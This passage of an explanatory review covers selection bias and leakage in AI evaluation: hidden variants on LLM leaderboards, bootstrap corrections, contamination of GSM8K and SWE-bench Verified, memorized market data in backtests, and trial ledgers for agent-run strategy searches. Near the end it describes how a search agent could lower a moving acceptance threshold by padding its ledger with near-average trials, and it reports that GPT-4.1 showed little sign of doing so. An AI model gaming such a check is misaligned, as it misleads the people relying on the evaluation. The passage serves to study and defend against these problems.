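When some pairs of variants are more alike than others, the calculation has to use the lowest correlation between any two variants. The average correlation could be high even with one unusual variant among 26 near-copies, and that variant gives the developer an extra chance of a lucky score.

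Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked freely downloadable models by their average accuracy on six benchmarks. They compared each model with the next model below it from a different developer, which gave 394 comparisons. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be significant, even without allowing for hidden variants. The typical lead was 0.17 standard errors.

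The leaderboard may still show that a model in tenth place is clearly better than one in 200th. But with 395 models in one ranking, neighbors are almost bound to be too close to separate. A developer who announces that its model has overtaken the one above it usually has no statistical support for the claim, and in such cases this is a bigger problem than hidden variants.

The curve is useful for the few larger leads. The top model was 2.61 standard errors ahead of its nearest rival from another developer:

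| Lowest correlation between variants | Hidden variants the lead survives | After allowing for errors in the estimated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

The right-hand column is lower because it allows for luck in the standard error and the correlation with the rival, which both come from the winner's own results. With that allowance, the lead would survive 27 hidden variants only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.85. In the 12 families of related public models that Yang and Chen examined on this leaderboard, the lowest correlation within a family was never above 0.79. The lead is therefore convincing if the developer tried five variants but probably not if it tried 27. Outsiders don't know which number is closer to the true one, since the figure of 27 comes from Meta's tests on a different leaderboard.

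On a newer version of the leaderboard, the fourth-placed model had a lead of 3.01 standard errors, which held up after accounting for 27 hidden variants under every correlation used as a main scenario.

### Which correlation to use

An analyst could easily use the wrong correlation, because it depends on how the benchmark results are combined. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen language model and tested them on MMLU and the much shorter GSM8K, which has 1,319 school math problems. The correlation between two variants was typically 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but 0.46 when they averaged the two benchmark scores, which is how the leaderboard would rank the models.

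The difference comes from the weighting. MMLU makes up 91% of the questions, so the pooled correlation mostly reflects MMLU, where the variants' answers had a correlation of 0.94. The leaderboard gives the two benchmarks equal weight, but GSM8K causes about 91% of the random variation in the average because its short test makes its score much noisier. The correlation on GSM8K was only 0.40. Weighting the two correlations by their shares of the variation gives 0.91 × 0.40 + 0.09 × 0.94, or about 0.45, very close to the measured value.

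An analyst who used 0.90 instead of 0.46 would underestimate the gain from picking the best variant by more than half. In the 500-question example, the analyst would estimate a gain of 1.2 points instead of 2.8.

The answer also depends on what "new data" means. The correlation of 0.46 is for new questions on the same subjects. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen redrew whole subjects, of which MMLU has 57, instead of single questions. A different mix of subjects raises or lowers all the siblings' scores together, so they then share most of the luck. The higher figure is probably the better one for judging how the models would do on a broader exam.

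The correlation between variants also depends on how they were trained. Families of variants trained on example answers had typical correlations of 0.42 to 0.58 on the average score. In a family trained on people's preferences between answers, the typical correlation was 0.81, because this training changed the model much less. A correlation measured on one company's variants may therefore be a poor estimate for another company's.

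### A bootstrap for the whole leaderboard

Selection bias arises even if every developer submits a single model, because the public ranking puts the highest score first. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026), whose title abbreviates "state of the art", estimates how much luck there is at each rank. Its main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix 500 real problems in published software. In February 2026, the benchmark's leaderboard listed 173 systems, with two tied for first at 79.2%.

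The method is a bootstrap, like White's Reality Check for trading rules, but it leaves the differences between the systems in place instead of resetting them all to zero:

1. Make a table with one row per task and one column per system, showing which tasks each system solved.
2. Draw 268 rows at random, allowing repeats. As in the Reality Check, using the same draw for every system preserves the correlation between them.
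3. Rank the systems on the drawn tasks. Take the winner's score on those tasks and subtract the same system's score on all 500. This is how much the draw flattered the winner.
4. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500.
6. Subtract the result from the published top score. Do the same for second place, third place and so on.

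The samples are smaller than the full test so that nearly tied systems swap places more often, as they would on new tests. An ordinary bootstrap draws 500 tasks and treats the gaps in the published scores as real, although some are due to luck. Drawing fewer tasks makes the noise larger relative to the gaps. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The ordinary bootstrap reduced this to 0.46 points, and the smaller samples reduced it to 0.21.

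Xu and colleagues also tried pulling every score toward the average of all the systems, much like the James–Stein estimator that worked well for independent trading strategies. This left an error of 1.10 points. The likely reason is that the 173 systems range from very weak to very strong, so most of the variation between them is real and the method barely moves the top score. It doesn't account for how closely the leaders are bunched.

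On the real leaderboard, the correction cuts the two leaders' scores by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the increases were smaller than the correction. Luck could therefore explain many of the announced records, although the comparison is a little unfair to the new leaders because the records they beat were probably inflated too.

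The same samples show how uncertain the ranking is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-placed system came first in 26.4%. For each system, Xu and colleagues find the range of ranks that covers the middle 80% of its results, which is first to sixth for both leaders. They then add systems to the top tier in leaderboard order, as long as all the ranges share at least one rank. Thirteen of the 173 systems end up in the top tier.

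That number depends heavily on the choices behind it. With 95% ranges instead of 80%, the top tier has 24 systems. The 500 tasks come from only 12 software projects, and when Xu and colleagues let all the tasks from a project vary together, the top tier shrank to four systems. The score correction hardly changed, so it seems more trustworthy than the tiers.

Small tests suffer most, as results from some of the 14 benchmarks they examined show:

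| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

To check the method on real data, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. They repeated this 200 times per benchmark. The correction reduced the winner's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73.

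The bootstrap correction can subtract too much when one model is clearly the best. In a simulated contest between two models with true accuracies of 50% and 60% on 500 tasks, the better model almost always wins, so the true bias is only about 0.01 points, but the bootstrap still subtracts about 0.18 points.

Benchmark builders can reduce the bias by adding tasks, but halving it takes four times as many tasks because the bias is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the winner's expected bias to half a point, and about 63,000 to reduce it to a tenth of a point.

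### What each method needs to know

The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for a search whose size someone has disclosed. The two leaderboard methods avoid that requirement in different ways:

| | Selection it corrects for | What the user needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflated Sharpe ratio | one researcher's trials | the winner's returns, the number of independent trials and the variance of their Sharpe ratios | evidence that the winner beats the luckiest worthless strategy |
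| Sensitivity curve | one developer's hidden variants | two models' results on every question, and an assumed correlation | the number of hidden variants the lead survives |
| Leaderboard bootstrap | the public ranking | every listed model's result on every task | a corrected score and a range of ranks |

The deflated Sharpe ratio tests whether a strategy has any merit, which makes sense for an investor who could hold cash instead. Few people care whether a leading language model is better than guessing, so Yang and Chen test its lead over a rival. Their test is also easier to pass. For 27 independent trials, a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95 requires a result about 3.6 standard errors above zero, while the sensitivity curve never requires a lead of more than 2.9 standard errors.

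The bootstrap needs no assumption about correlation, because the full table of results already reflects it. But it can't account for variants missing from the table. If one of the SWE-bench leaders was the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants with a correlation of 0.9, its score would include about 1.1 more points of luck. Resampling the same 500 tasks would not separate those points from skill. The two leaderboard methods therefore complement each other, and a leaderboard that publishes results for every question makes both possible.

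Neither reduces noise from the scoring itself. Many benchmarks use a language model to judge the answers, and a different judge might give different scores. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the choice of judge caused 44% of the variance in a safety benchmark's average score. Adding questions doesn't reduce that variance. Using three judges and three prompt wordings rather than one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Less noise also means that picking the best variant gains less from luck. Yang and Chen cite Messing's estimate that picking the best of 27 variants could gain 56 rating points under a single scoring setup, and 32 under a better design.

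None of the three methods corrects for adaptive reuse either. Yang and Chen's guarantee holds however a developer chooses among a fixed set of variants, but it fails if the developer designs new variants in response to earlier scores.

Leaked answers are even harder to catch with these methods. Some of SWE-bench's answers may have been in the models' training data, and a model that had memorized them would look like a clear winner. Its lead would hold up on the sensitivity curve even assuming thousands of hidden variants, and it would come first in nearly every bootstrap sample.

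## Test answers in the training data

Leakage can make a strategy look so good that no correction for luck matters. *What survives honest evaluation?* demonstrates this with a planted strategy that traded on future prices. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35, and it passed both the deflated Sharpe ratio and the test for the probability of backtest overfitting. Both tests worked correctly, because luck can't explain a ratio of 35, and a strategy that trades on future prices wins in every part of the history.

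Anyone would be suspicious of a ratio of 35. Leakage is harder to notice when a language model has memorized only some of the answers and gets a believable score. This can happen on benchmarks and in backtests where a model trades in markets described in its training data.

### Looking for leaked questions

Developers commonly delete training documents that share long runs of words with a benchmark, and some also delete text with a similar meaning (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). These filters miss some copies. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data, so they look for signs of leakage in the model's answers. Some methods rely on the training cutoff, the date after which no text went into training.

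| Method | Sign of leakage | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Write new questions that match the old ones | lower scores on the new questions | the new questions are harder |
| Reword or disguise the old questions | lower scores on the disguised questions | the disguise makes the task harder |
| Compare questions from before and after the training cutoff | lower scores on the later questions | the later questions cover different material |
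| Ask the model to recite a question or answer | details that the prompt didn't contain | a good guess |

A clean result can mislead too. A model that fails to recite an answer may still produce it in response to a different prompt.

### GSM1k, a rebuilt arithmetic test

OpenAI published GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems, in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95% on it, and many researchers suspected that some had been trained on the problems. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a matching test called GSM1k, much as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet.

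Zhang and colleagues asked people to write new problems without help from language models. Each problem had to take a set number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if any answer differed from the intended one. This check and a final audit cut 2,108 problems to 1,375. The researchers dropped another 170 so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k.

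Accuracy fell by up to about 8 percentage points on the new problems in GSM1k. For a model with 80% accuracy, the gap between two tests of this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a drop of 8 points is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a drop of 2 points could be. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k in almost every size and version, which is better evidence than a large drop for any single model.

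Zhang and colleagues checked in several ways whether the new problems were simply harder. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Only 14 people took part in the timed test, so it can't rule out a modest difference in difficulty.

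The differences between models are more convincing evidence of contamination. If GSM1k were harder, models of similar ability should have lost similar amounts of accuracy, but the GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or none. The models that lost the most also tended to assign a higher probability to the exact wording of the GSM8k problems, with a rank correlation of 0.6.

A small gap doesn't prove that a model never saw the old questions, because a model that can already solve a problem gains nothing from having seen the answer. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone, and think the largest model was probably good enough at arithmetic to solve the problems without relying on memorized answers. Matched tests therefore measure how much leakage raised a score, not whether it occurred.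 Even the models with large gaps had real ability. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

New tests also become less reliable as their questions leak into training data. To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send the GSM1k questions to the developers' systems, so they held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked. They kept GSM1k private at first but promised to release it by June 2025.

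Other researchers change a familiar question so that its correct answer changes too. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) did this with simple Chinese reasoning problems, and the performance of leading models of the time fell by more than half in some cases. This suggests that the models were repeating familiar solutions, but a model might also treat the change as a typo and answer the original question.

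### Exposure on SWE-bench Verified

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are bugs that programmers had already fixed in popular Python projects. The research group Epoch AI explains that the model gets the code from before the fix and a description of the problem, while the human-written fix and the tests stay hidden. But the projects are public, so a developer who trains a model on later versions of the code also trains it on the answers. Correcting the leading models' scores for luck lowers them by about a point, but doesn't account for training on the answers.

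OpenAI selected the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified in 2024. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on them and urged other developers to stop too. It gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had used GPT-5 to question three models about every task. GPT-5 had the fix and could adjust its questions over 15 turns, and another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much.

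All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the new line of code when given only the task's ID, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the original code. This is strong evidence that the models had been trained on those tasks, but OpenAI didn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall.

Flaws in the benchmark make leaked answers more useful. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently and found serious problems in 82 of them (59.4%). For example, some tests accept only a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentions. A model that has memorized the fix can pass such a test, while a better programmer who hasn't seen the fix will probably fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that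 was introduced in a later version of the software and that the description didn't require.

If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible without such knowledge, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Some of those tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, but there was little room left for better programming to raise the score.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. When it questioned models about that benchmark, it found some leakage there too, but less often, and no model recited a complete fix. Researchers continued to use the older benchmark. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) still described it as widely adopted for evaluating leading coding agents.

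They tried to measure how much the models depended on familiar code by disguising it:

1. They rewrote the problem description.
2. They renamed files, functions and other parts of the project consistently, so that "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite" everywhere.
3. They changed the order of functions within each file.
4. They rewrote the code near the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same way.

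Test runs confirmed that the reordered and rewritten code still worked and still contained the bug. All four changes together lowered four models' scores by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming lowered scores more than any other single change. On tasks that were newer than the models, the same changes didn't lower scores, although the models needed more steps. Chen and colleagues conclude that the changes don't make the tasks themselves harder.

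This is a good control, but the drop still combines two kinds of memory. A model may remember the fix, or it may just know a famous project well, which is useful in real work. If the newer tasks came from less familiar projects, a disguise would remove little of either kind, so the control can't separate them. The drop of 6 to 14 points is therefore probably closer to an upper limit on the effect of remembered answers than to an estimate of it, although the effect could be larger if models recognize some bugs despite the disguise.

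### The October 2026 audit

Chen and colleagues also tested recall by showing models a small part of each problem description and gradually revealing more. For every model, experts saw clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of tasks. But the signs included naming the right file, which a model might do from general knowledge of the project. To check whether it did, researchers need to test the models on similar tasks from outside the benchmark.

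In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) matched benchmark tasks with other bug fixes of similar age and size from the same projects. They removed every pair in which either description named the right file, which left 100 pairs. GPT-4.1 included a correct file among its three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others. The 95% interval for the gap is −3 to +23 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 64% and 57%, with an interval of −7 to +21 points.

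Models can therefore often find the right file for a bug that isn't in the benchmark, so naming the file is weak evidence that a model has seen a particular task. The audit doesn't settle whether the gap is real. An audit would need roughly 350 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points. Screening removed about half of the pairs, so even using all 500 benchmark tasks would leave only about 250. The comparison tasks were also public and may have been in the training data, which would shrink the gap.

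Yang and colleagues also tried to measure whether models could reproduce the fixes, but their scoring program detected only one of the five reproductions that human reviewers identified, and they left the question unresolved.

The audit covered nine setups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents on coding, science, web browsing and customer service. For each setup, Yang and colleagues asked whether answers could have leaked through training, through a web search during the test, or through the testing software. They ruled out none of these 27 possible leaks. This is only weak evidence that answers did leak, because they required complete evidence to rule out a leak, and leaderboards often lack the necessary records.

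The audit confirmed leaks in four setups, one of them historical. In all four, the testing software had exposed answers or other hidden test information, so filtering the training data would not have prevented the leaks. In a separate check, 7 of 40 web searches about SWE-bench tasks led directly to the solution, but the audit didn't establish that any agent had looked one up.

Yang and colleagues say their results don't show whether the tasks were in the training data, how common contamination is, or whether it raised scores. OpenAI's examples show that some tasks were in the training data of some models. How much contamination affected scores remains unknown.

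### Models that remember the market

A language model in a backtest may already know how the market moved, even if the researcher gives it only information from before each trade. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, measured how much GPT-4o remembered. Its training cutoff was October 2023, and they asked it for economic figures and stock prices from before and after that date. For the first three rows of this table, the model got only the name of the series and the date:

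| What GPT-4o had to supply | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 closing level, average error | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| Direction of the S&P 500's daily change | 81% correct | 46% correct |
| US unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Month and year of a day's *Wall Street Journal* front-page headlines | 90% correct | 21% correct |

Predicting the market's direction correctly on 81% of days would be very profitable. If the model were right equally often about large and small moves, betting on its answers would produce an annual Sharpe ratio of about 9. That ratio would pass a deflated Sharpe ratio test on one year of data, even after a million trials.

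The model's recall was most accurate for large companies and recent years. Over the decade before the cutoff, its average error for monthly stock prices was 3% for the largest fifth of companies and 15% for the smallest fifth. A backtest on a few famous stocks is therefore especially vulnerable to contamination from memorized prices.

Leakage can also affect tasks that don't look like forecasting. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a model that rates the tone of a 2007 newspaper article about housing. A reader at the time might have called the article optimistic, but a model trained on text about the 2008 crash may rate it negative. A strategy based on those ratings would use hindsight even though every article was available at the time. Copying company names or reported figures from a document is usually safe, because later events don't change the right answer.

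### Hiding dates and names

Researchers sometimes tell a model to ignore everything after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010, then asked whether economic growth in each quarter was above 2.5%. When the instruction appeared only in the system prompt, the model was right for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later quarters. When they repeated the instruction in the question, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right for 69% of the rest.

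The lower figure doesn't establish success, because the model could still have contained information that it left out of its answers. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, researchers can't determine from a model's answers what it would have predicted if it had never seen the later data. A correct forecast may come from skill or memory, and a wrong one may be a real mistake or the result of imitating a forecaster of the time. The same problem applies to training a model to "forget", unless researchers can check what changed inside it.

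Hiding names and dates can fail because the model can work them out from the remaining text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a furniture company's report to investors with the names, numbers, places and dates removed. The text still mentioned retail design centers, production delays and a change in tax law, and the model correctly identified the company as Ethan Allen and the date as the first quarter of 2018. It identified the company in every such report from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in 31% of those from the smallest third of companies.

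Companies are harder to identify from short texts. Given single headlines about the largest companies, with the names hidden, GPT-4o named the right company 7.5% of the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that this is five times the rate for random guessing, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have been right 7.0% of the time. They also cite an earlier study in which hiding company names improved trading results within the training period, apparently because the model's general associations with a company interfered with its predictions. Hiding names in short headlines may therefore work fairly well, although nobody can prove that a model hasn't recognized the period from some other clue.

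*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on memorization. The test is intended to diagnose the problem rather than remove it.

### Trading agents before and after the cutoff

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents, each running on GPT-4o, on stocks in the Nasdaq-100 index. One test covered the middle half of 2021, before the model's training cutoff, and the other the second half of 2024, after it. The market rose about 13% to 14% in both periods. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later period, and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower.

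Leakage would push the result in this direction, but the evidence is thin. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of data has a standard error of about 1.4, so the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 2. The five agents also used the same model, stocks and periods, so chance probably affected their results in similar ways. Falls of this size also happen without a language model. The bank strategies that Suhonen and colleagues studied lost about three-quarters of their Sharpe ratio after launch.

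In another experiment, *Profit Mirage* changed the information the agents received, for instance by deleting news or replacing prices with a random series. Between 69% and 82% of their predictions stayed the same. This suggests that the predictions depended little on the inputs. It doesn't necessarily mean that the agents had memorized the outcomes, because an agent that recommends buying nearly every famous stock would also rarely change its predictions.

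In the most informative experiment, Li, Zeng and colleagues trained two small models on market data from 2020 to 2022 and tested them on the first half of 2022. Accuracy on this test rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other, while their accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth. The cause is clear because the researchers put the answers into the training data themselves. The experiment does not measure how much a commercial model gains from ordinary web text.

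### Twenty years and many more stocks

Published tests of trading agents are often very small. FinMem was tested on five stocks over six months, and another agent on three stocks over three months. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a testing system, FINSABER, to re-examine two of these agents over 2004 to 2024.

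Li, Kim and colleagues first reran FinMem on its original six months. Its developers had reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for Tesla shares, but the rerun produced 0.40 with GPT-4o and 0.93 with a smaller version of the model. The market was the same each time, so much of the original result seems to have depended on the details of the setup.

For the longer test, they drew stocks from the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the start of each period, including those that later left the stock market. Using only companies that are famous today is another form of leakage, because it tells the strategy which ones did well. The average Sharpe ratios were:

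| Strategy | Five stocks chosen at random | Stocks with high past returns |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| ARIMA, a standard statistical forecast | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| FinMem | −0.25 | 0.03 |

On stocks with high past returns, FinAgent earned the highest average return, 14% a year against 10% for buy and hold, though its average Sharpe ratio was much lower. A few very large gains could produce that combination.

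FINSABER doesn't remove what the model remembers from its training data. Li, Kim and colleagues argue that any leakage would have helped the agents, so their poor results are even worse than they look. This is a sound argument against these two agents. The results also show that a model can know a great deal about past prices and still trade poorly. The agents' prompts asked them to analyze news and prices, not to recall the next day's close, and the test included many companies that GPT-4o probably remembered poorly. The recall experiments measure how much leakage is possible, and a particular backtest may contain much less.

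### Remedies and their costs

In a benchmark, people can write new questions. OpenAI recommends tests written privately by experts and graded by trained reviewers, and acknowledges that they take a lot of resources. Other benchmarks keep adding newly fixed bugs, but Chen and colleagues say these remain limited in size and in the kinds of problems they cover. In finance, nobody can write another 20 years of prices, so the choices are worse:

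| Remedy | Advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test only on data from after the cutoff | the outcomes weren't in the training text | very short samples |
| Use models trained only on text up to each test date | allows tests on decades of history | many separate models, with less text for the early ones |
| Record forecasts before the outcome | nobody can choose the test period with hindsight | results arrive no faster than events |

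Lopez-Lira and colleagues had 17 months of data from after the model's training cutoff for most of their economic series. Over that period, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.84, so even a strategy with a true ratio of 1 would usually fail a significance test. Reaching an expected t-statistic of 2 takes four years of data if the true ratio is 1, and 16 years if it is 0.5. By then developers will have replaced the model several times, and the newer models' training data will include text about the test period. Trading many stocks at once helps only if their results are fairly independent.

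Researchers often run the main test on older data and use the few months after the model's training cutoff as a check. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that this check has too little data to work. If memory raised a model's accuracy on monthly market direction from 50% to 70%, comparing accuracy before and after the cutoff would miss the difference more than half the time, because accuracy measured over 17 later months has a standard error of 12 percentage points. The later data should be the main test if there is enough of it to be informative.

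Developers also don't always publish a cutoff. Yang and colleagues found none for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so they couldn't tell which tasks were new to it.

Several research groups have trained series of models on text in chronological order, so that the training data for a 2010 model includes nothing written later. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric study, argues that economists can manage leakage through their choice of model and research design. Training models only on text up to a given date is the only remedy that permits a long backtest. But less digital text exists from earlier decades, so a poor result for an early year may only reflect a weaker model. The results also may not apply to the commercial model a fund wants to use. The researcher who designs the strategy still knows about later events, such as the 2008 crisis, and that knowledge can influence the design.

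*Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities (2023)* made an early case for testing models on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. It entered GPT-4 in a forecasting tournament, with the hypothesis and analysis plan registered in advance. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tested models on economic indicators that governments had not yet released. A monthly indicator provides only twelve results a year, so it takes a long time to distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one.

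A live test keeps the outcome out of the training data, but a firm can still introduce selection bias by running many trading agents live and publishing only the best result.

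## AI agents that run many trials on the same data

An AI agent can search for trading strategies on its own. A language model proposes a strategy, a program backtests it, and the model uses the result to propose the next one. A search through a hundred strategies takes about an hour and costs a few dollars. Automating the search makes selection bias and adaptive reuse much easier to produce, but it also makes the trials easier to count, because software runs each one and can record it.

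### Trial ledgers

A trial ledger is a record of every trial in a search, including the failures. It shows how many trials were run and how much their Sharpe ratios varied. Both numbers are needed to calculate a deflated Sharpe ratio, and outsiders usually don't have them.

*What survives honest evaluation?* describes a system in which the agent can't test a strategy without the result going into the ledger. The agent builds strategies from a fixed list of indicators and portfolio rules instead of writing its own code, and one program tests every finished strategy and records the score. No indicator on the list uses future prices, which matters because a ledger can't detect leakage.

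In the main experiment, the language model GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for trading large American stocks, 99 of which were valid. A few reference strategies brought the total in the ledger to 102 trials.

| | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2021 (in-sample) | Sharpe ratio, 2022–2025 (out-of-sample) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's best strategy | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| Holding all the stocks equally | 1.15 | 0.60 |

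If the agent had tried only its best strategy, the deflated Sharpe ratio would have been above 0.999. With 102 trials, luck alone would be expected to produce a Sharpe ratio of 1.21, so the deflated Sharpe ratio was only 0.86, below the usual requirement of 0.95. The probability of backtest overfitting was just 1%, however, because most of the agent's other strategies lost money and the best one could easily stay in the top half without being good.

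The experiment also included five shorter searches of 18 trials each. All five found similar strategies that were profitable out of sample, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but none passed the deflated Sharpe ratio test. Their agreement is weak evidence, because the searches used the same prices and the strategies did about as well as holding the stocks. The test also adjusted each Sharpe ratio only for the 18 trials in its own search. Someone who ran all five searches and reported the best result would need to adjust for all 90 trials.

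*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* tested whether language models can predict stock returns from news. It recorded a broader range of trials, 545 in all, which included choices of news filters, models and baselines as well as trading strategies. The researchers fixed their analysis plan before they looked at the test period, and software logged every access to the test data. The rank correlation between their own model's predictions and stock movements was 0.055 and 0.065 in two validation quarters, but only 0.020 in the test period. The highest deflated Sharpe ratio of any strategy was 0.024.

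The researchers then explored the data further, bringing the ledger to 1,620 trials. They checked 75 combinations of model and condition, looking for conditions under which the predictions worked better after the market opened. Eight combinations passed a strict rule in both validation quarters. On the test data, the effect changed sign in five of the eight and was small in the other three. Trading strategies based on these combinations had validation Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8, but all lost money on the test data after costs.

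Tripling the number of trials would raise the deflated threshold by only about 10%, from an annual Sharpe ratio of 4.2 to 4.6. But the number of trials doesn't show how much the researchers had learned before each one. They disclose that their AI research assistant had looked at some test-period statistics before they designed the exploratory analysis, and that this influenced the design. No formula based on the number of trials corrects for this, although a ledger can record that it happened.

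### A threshold that moves during the search

Both studies applied the correction after the search was over. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, put it inside the search. After each trial, the program recalculates the threshold:

threshold = √V × B(N)

The luck threshold comes from the deflated Sharpe ratio, with the variance *V* and the number of trials *N* taken from the ledger so far. The program accepts a new strategy only if it beats the current best and exceeds the threshold. At the end, the program checks the winner again and reports "no certifiable discovery" if it no longer exceeds the threshold.

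The trouble is that the agent can lower this threshold by proposing mediocre strategies. Suppose it adds a trial whose Sharpe ratio equals the average of the *N* trials so far:

1. The new trial adds nothing to the sum of squared distances from the average, but the variance now divides that sum by *N* instead of *N* − 1. The standard deviation, √V, falls by a fraction of about 1/(2N).
2. B(N) grows roughly like √(2 ln N), so one more trial raises it by a fraction of about 1/(2N ln N).
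3. The second fraction is smaller than the first whenever ln N is above 1, which means from three trials onward. The threshold therefore falls.

After 100 trials, one more average trial lowers the threshold by about 0.4%, and the effect accumulates. Suppose the first 30 trials have a standard deviation of 0.45, which puts the threshold at 0.93. If the agent adds 30 trials whose Sharpe ratios equal the average, B(N) rises from 2.07 to 2.35, but the standard deviation falls to 0.32 and the threshold to 0.74. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.8 would now pass, even though the agent has doubled the number of trials and learned nothing new about the strategy.

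Near-copies are harder to reject than exact copies because they are genuine trials. Any trial within about one standard deviation of the average lowers the threshold, so a search could lower it without anyone intending that.

Gençay proposes two defences. The first is a variance floor, which stops the formula from using a value of *V* below 0.12, a minimum set beforehand from the records of earlier searches. The second is a threshold that never falls, so padding the ledger can't undo an earlier increase. Gençay tested both by inserting 30 nearly average trials into the records of 12 real searches, after the first 30 trials. The unprotected threshold fell by a median of 0.18, close to the fall in the example above. With the variance floor it fell by 0.05, and with the second defence it didn't fall.

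Because the threshold never falls, one unusually good or bad trial can raise it permanently. The drawback is that an agent that already has an acceptable strategy does better to propose minor variations on it than to try something new.

Gençay uses the full number of trials in the formula during the search and only afterward calculates the effective number, which gives near-copies less weight than independent strategies. Using the effective number during the search would make the problem worse, because near-copies would then lower both *V* and the count.

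There is little evidence that language models exploit the weakness. When GPT-4.1 could see the unprotected threshold, 69% of its strategies were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it saw only ordinary scores and 64% with a never-falling threshold. Each setting had only three searches, and the difference between 69% and 65% almost disappeared under stricter or looser definitions of a near-copy.

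### Thirty-seven searches, one accepted strategy

Gençay used GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 to run 53 searches, most with about 100 trials. The searches covered 453 American stocks and, in a smaller experiment, 39 exchange-traded funds. In 37 "gated" searches the agent had to clear the moving threshold, and in the other 16 it simply reported its best strategy.

All 16 ungated searches reported a strategy. Of the gated searches, 36 reported finding nothing certifiable. The one accepted strategy had an out-of-sample Sharpe ratio of 0.58, with a 95% interval of −0.29 to 1.54. The interval for every selected strategy in the study, gated or not, included zero.

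The gate changed the claims made from the searches but didn't lead to better strategies. It isn't clear whether there were any to find. The intervals typically extended 0.9 in each direction, so a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 would probably have looked the same as a worthless one. Unlike Zheng, who planted good strategies when testing the deflated Sharpe ratio, Gençay planted none, so Gençay's study can't show how often the gate would reject a good strategy.

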